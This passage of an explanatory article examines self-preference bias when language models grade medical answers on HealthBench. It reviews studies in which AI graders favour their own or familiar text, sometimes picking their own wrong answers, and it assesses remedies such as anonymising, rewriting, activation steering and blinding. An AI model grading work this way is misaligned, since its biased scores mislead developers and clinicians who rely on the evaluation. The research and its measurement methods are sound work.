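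Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench scores allow this calculation for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's answers scored 17.4 points higher than Sonnet's in the reference vote. That lead was 2.6 points larger when GPT-5 graded and about 0.3 points larger when Sonnet graded, so $F$ is about 2.3 points. Judging by the vote, nearly all of this seems to come from GPT-5. Both models were grading their own answers, so $F$ here measures self-preference rather than family preference. The same calculation would measure family preference if GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 graded newer models from both developers.

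OpenAI and Anthropic could each run this test on HealthBench Professional by grading one shared set of answers. Including the physicians' answers in the set would also give $\Delta_K$ for both developers' claims against physicians.

### A bias that every grader shares

A cross-grader check detects only differences between graders. If every model prefers machine-written text to physicians' text, changing the grader doesn't remove the preference. Let $b_D$ and $b_K$ be the points that the two graders wrongly add to the model's lead over physicians. If the true lead is $L$:

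$$\Delta_K = (L + b_D) - (L + b_K) = b_D - b_K$$

Suppose the model deserves a 5-point lead over physicians, but every grader adds 7 points because it scores a familiar style as competence. All the graders will give the model a 12-point lead, and $\Delta_K$ will be zero. A jury of those graders would also give it a 12-point lead, no matter how many developers' models it included.

The size of a nonzero $\Delta_K$ can mislead in the same way. If the developer's grader adds 10 points and the competitor's adds 7, $\Delta_K$ is 3. Subtracting 3 points from the published lead would still leave it 7 points too large. $\Delta_K$ is therefore a minimum estimate of the original grader's bias when the competitor's grader also favours the model. Measuring the rest requires physicians' verdicts on both sets of answers.

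## Hide the author's identity and style from the grader

To reduce a bias that every grader shares, an evaluator can change what the grader reads, so that physicians' and models' answers look alike.

HealthBench already withholds names. The grading instructions that Pombal and colleagues reproduce call the text being marked "the last assistant response", whoever wrote it. But the text can still reveal its author through its wording, layout and length, or through its resemblance to what the grader would have written. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that a language model can't see physical objects. People preferred the plain list, as did GPT-3.5 when used as a grader, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

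The rest of the conversation may also help the grader identify who wrote the final answer. In HealthBench Professional, any earlier replies shown to the grader come from ChatGPT for Clinicians. A related model's final answer would match those replies more closely than a physician's would.

### Recognition and familiarity

One of the two main explanations for how these cues produce a bias, proposed by Panickssery and colleagues, is that a grader favours its own text because it recognises it. When shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. The researchers then used 500 news articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred it. Better writing didn't explain this, because graders slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before training. Panickssery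 and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

They also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own label. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that graders favour predictable text, meaning text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words):

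$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $i$ given all the tokens before it. For example, three tokens in a chatbot's sentence with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.625 have a perplexity of 2, while three tokens in a physician's shorthand with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 have a perplexity of 10.

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. Most of the graders they could test favoured the answer with lower perplexity more than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they chose its answer, but on only 42.5% of those where they chose the other one. The researchers couldn't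 obtain GPT-4's perplexity values, so they didn't test whether perplexity explained its bias.

A grader that favors text it recognizes as its own would put physicians at a disadvantage mainly against the grader's own model, whereas one that favors a familiar style would put them at a disadvantage against any model that writes in a similar way, including a competitor's.

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine graders whose developers publish the model weights. The table shows self-preference ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column covers only the quarter of answers that were most predictable to each grader.

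| Benchmark | Grader recognised its own output | Grader didn't recognise it | Most predictable quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) |
| IFEval | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) |

Recognition clearly makes a difference on HealthBench, but a ratio of 1.01 means graders treated recognised answers much like other models' answers. They were stricter with their own answers when they failed to recognise them. The mix of graders could also explain part of the gap. If the Llama models, which grade their own answers harshly, rarely recognised their own text, they would lower the figures in the second column. A stronger test would check whether graders excuse *other* authors' failures more often when they mistake the text for their own.

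If familiarity explained all self-preference, the ratio should fall to about 1 among equally predictable answers. It stays at 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so perplexity isn't the full explanation there. The HealthBench figure of 1.03 is less informative because the nine graders' ratios already average about 1 before any control. GPT-5, the most biased grader on HealthBench, wasn't among the nine.

None of this rules out that graders mark physicians down because their writing is less familiar, since every answer came from a model. *Who Judges Matters* records how likely each response is according to the grader's own model, then checks how much the estimated family preference changes once the analysis includes that likelihood. An evaluator could test for a familiarity effect in physicians' answers the same way if the grader's token probabilities are available.

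### Remove names and change a few words

The simplest remedy is to delete names, signatures and stock phrases such as "as an AI language model". This takes almost no effort, but graders in several studies favoured their own text without seeing any names. In Ansari and colleagues' simulated consultations, revealing who the authors were made little difference.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explain their choices. Each grader compared its own answer with another model's. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. The table covers four of the nine graders, and its two middle columns show how often each grader chose the other model's correct answer over its own wrong one.

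| Grader | Correct choice, original | Correct choice, two words changed | Recognised its own answer, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

That is a real improvement for such a small edit, but three of these graders still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Recognizing their own answers also can't be the only reason graders prefer them. Mistral Small identified its own answer in only 8% of cases, yet chose it in 73% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

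Mahbub and Feng checked whether the edit worked by making the answers worse. They showed the same edited answers to graders that hadn't written them, and those graders' preferences changed much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the edit, without telling them which was which, and found no difference in quality. When cases where the grader's own answer was correct are included, accuracy rose for six of the nine graders but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest.

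Substituting synonyms is riskier in medicine. "Acute" and "severe" can be interchangeable in everyday English, but to a physician, acute pain is pain that began recently, and it may be mild. A clinician should approve each substitution. The evaluator should also edit the physicians' answers in the same way. Mahbub and Feng's experiment didn't test this because it changed only one answer in each pair.

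### Standardise layout and length

An evaluator can also strip headings, bold type and bullet points, and give every author the same word limit. These steps remove the most visible differences between a chatbot's page of advice and a physician's short paragraph.

There is little evidence that hiding the author's identity and style reduces self-preference bias. Panickssery and colleagues matched the punctuation and opening capitals of the models' summaries to those of the human summaries, but the graders' self-preference was still strongest against the human summaries. Pombal and colleagues divided each grader's own HealthBench answers into four groups by length. The self-preference ratio rose from 0.96 for the shortest group to 1.10 for the longest, so limiting length could help a little. A limit would also apply before grading, unlike HealthBench Professional's length deduction.

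Hiding style by changing layout and length can make an answer worse, because both can be part of good care. A numbered list helps someone follow emergency instructions, and a rubric may rightly reward it. A word limit also changes the test, because a model that covers ten relevant points in 600 words may have room for only four in 200.

One solution is to split the rubric so that the grader marks medical content on the standardised answers and physicians mark the criteria labelled "communication quality" on the originals. A clinician can also compare each standardised answer with its original and note any advice that is missing or harder to follow.

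### Have a third model rewrite every answer

A more thorough approach is to have a separate model rewrite all the answers in one style. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair. They measured self-preference as the percentage of pairs in which a grader chose its own answer, minus the percentage in which a panel of other models chose the grader's answer.

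| Grader | New style | Self-preference before | Self-preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Rewriting removed between 30% and 61% of the measured bias. These figures depend on the panel, which in its original form agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 examples.

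The rewriter should be unrelated to both the grader and the models under test. Mahbub and Feng also had each grader paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would sound like the grader. Self-preference rose, though they had expected it to fall. They concluded that, without differences in style, graders instead favored whichever answer they agreed with. Even an unrelated rewriter can't correct a false medical belief that the grader shares with the model it is grading.

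#### What rewriting can do to medical advice

*Beyond the Surface* checked for lost content by comparing numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting, which largely overlapped. That may be good enough for general requests, but two texts can have very similar representations even if one gives a dose of 5 mg and the other 50 mg. Mahbub and Feng had a much better check when they restyled computer code. They ran the new version and discarded it if its output had changed, which happened in 2% of cases. Medical advice has no equivalent test, so clinicians have to compare the versions themselves, checking every dose, duration, warning and "unless", and looking for anything the rewriter added or corrected.

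They should count the changes separately for models and physicians, because uneven losses can be mistaken for a successful correction of bias. Suppose a model deserves 60 points and physicians deserve 45. If rewriting removes 6% of the model's points because its answers are long, but only 2% of the physicians' points, the model's lead falls from 15 to 12.3 points even if the grader was never biased.

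To separate lost content from removed bias, blinded physicians can grade both versions as well:

$$\text{style effect} = \big[L_G(\text{original}) - L_G(\text{rewritten})\big] - \big[L_P(\text{original}) - L_P(\text{rewritten})\big]$$

$L_G$ is the model's lead over physicians when the grader scores the answers, and $L_P$ is its lead when the blinded panel does. If rewriting cuts $L_G$ from 15 points to 9 and $L_P$ from 11 to 9, then 4 of the 6 points lost under the grader come from its reaction to style. Different panel members should read each version so that nobody judges the same answer twice.

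Rewriting can also give every answer the rewriter's style. A hurried physician's note may become friendly and well organised, and gain communication points that the physician didn't earn. The evaluator should therefore grade communication on the original answers here too. The evaluator can repeat the test with a rewriter from another developer. If the models' lead over the physicians clearly differs between the two versions, the rewriter is affecting the result.

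### Reduce each answer to clinical claims

The evaluator could give the grader a list of the clinical claims in each answer instead of the full text. A response about chest pain might become "call an ambulance now", "chew an aspirin unless allergic" and "do not drive to hospital". Neither Mahbub and Feng nor Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this, so their results don't show how much bias it would remove. The paraphrasing experiment suggests that some would remain, since a grader can still favour claims it agrees with.

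A small error in the list can change the score a lot. In the invented chest-pain case from the start, the response lost 8 points for stating that the father "is having a heart attack". If that claim is listed as "may be having a heart attack", even a perfect grader won't deduct those points, and the score rises from 0.32 to 0.68.

Lists also lose the order and emphasis of the advice, and they can separate a warning from the treatment it applies to. They don't fully hide the author either, because a list of thirty claims probably came from a model and a list of six from a physician.

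Two clinicians can check a sample of the automatic lists by listing the claims in the original answers themselves. The evaluator then counts, separately for models and physicians, how many of the clinicians' claims are missing from the automatic list and how many claims on the automatic list are absent from the answer. The grader should see the full answer for any criterion about tone, clarity or the order of steps.

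### Adjust the grader's internal activations

The most invasive remedy changes the grader rather than the answers. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity as it runs. The vector can be calculated as the difference between the model's average activity during biased choices and its average activity during unbiased ones, or it can be adjusted until it makes the model choose the desired answer.

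The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided by majority vote which summary was better. The table shows how many of Llama's choices each method reversed. "Labelled" means the researchers told Llama which summary it had written. A good method has a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
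|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimised vector, unlabelled | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, unlabelled | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes, but they also reversed many justified ones. If a grader voted for itself 100 times and 80 of those votes were justified, the optimised vector without labels would correct about 19 of the 20 unjustified votes and wrongly reverse about 38 of the justified ones. Fine-tuning would correct about 10 and wrongly reverse about 9. The optimised vector would also create new self-preference by turning half of the justified votes for the rival into votes for the grader's own answer.

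A written reminder about self-preference corrected none of the biased votes, so telling the grader to be fair is no substitute for steering. Steering requires access to the grader's internals, which only the developer has for a closed model like GPT-5.4. The experiment covered one small grader and pairwise choices between news summaries. Before using steering on a medical rubric, a developer should test it on criteria that physicians have already judged and report undeserved credit and wrongly withheld credit for each author. Steering isn't ready for this use if it changes correct verdicts as often as biased ones.

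### Blind the physician raters

Physicians who check the grader need blinding too, since labels could sway them as they swayed the lawyers in the study mentioned earlier.

Blinding isn't always possible. OpenAI's physician advisers knew they were rating ChatGPT for Clinicians when they tried it in their daily work, so their opinion of the product could have affected their ratings.

In a written comparison, the evaluator can remove names and stock phrases, randomise the order, and ask authors to write to a similar length. Physicians may still recognise a chatbot's style. To check, the evaluator should ask them to guess who wrote each answer after they have given their verdicts, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for clues. With 200 pairs, guessing at random would give between about 43% and 57% correct answers. A rate of 70% would mean the blinding had partly failed.

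Failed blinding matters most if it changes the verdicts. These numbers are invented:

| Physician's guess about the author | Pairs | Chose the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 140 | 42% |
| Wrong | 60 | 68% |

These physicians chose the model's answer far less often when they correctly identified its author. They may have marked down answers they believed came from a model, or they may have assumed the worse answer was the model's. To tell these apart, the evaluator can give a second panel the same pairs with randomly assigned author labels. If an answer gets lower ratings when it is labeled as AI-written, the physicians are biased against AI-written answers.
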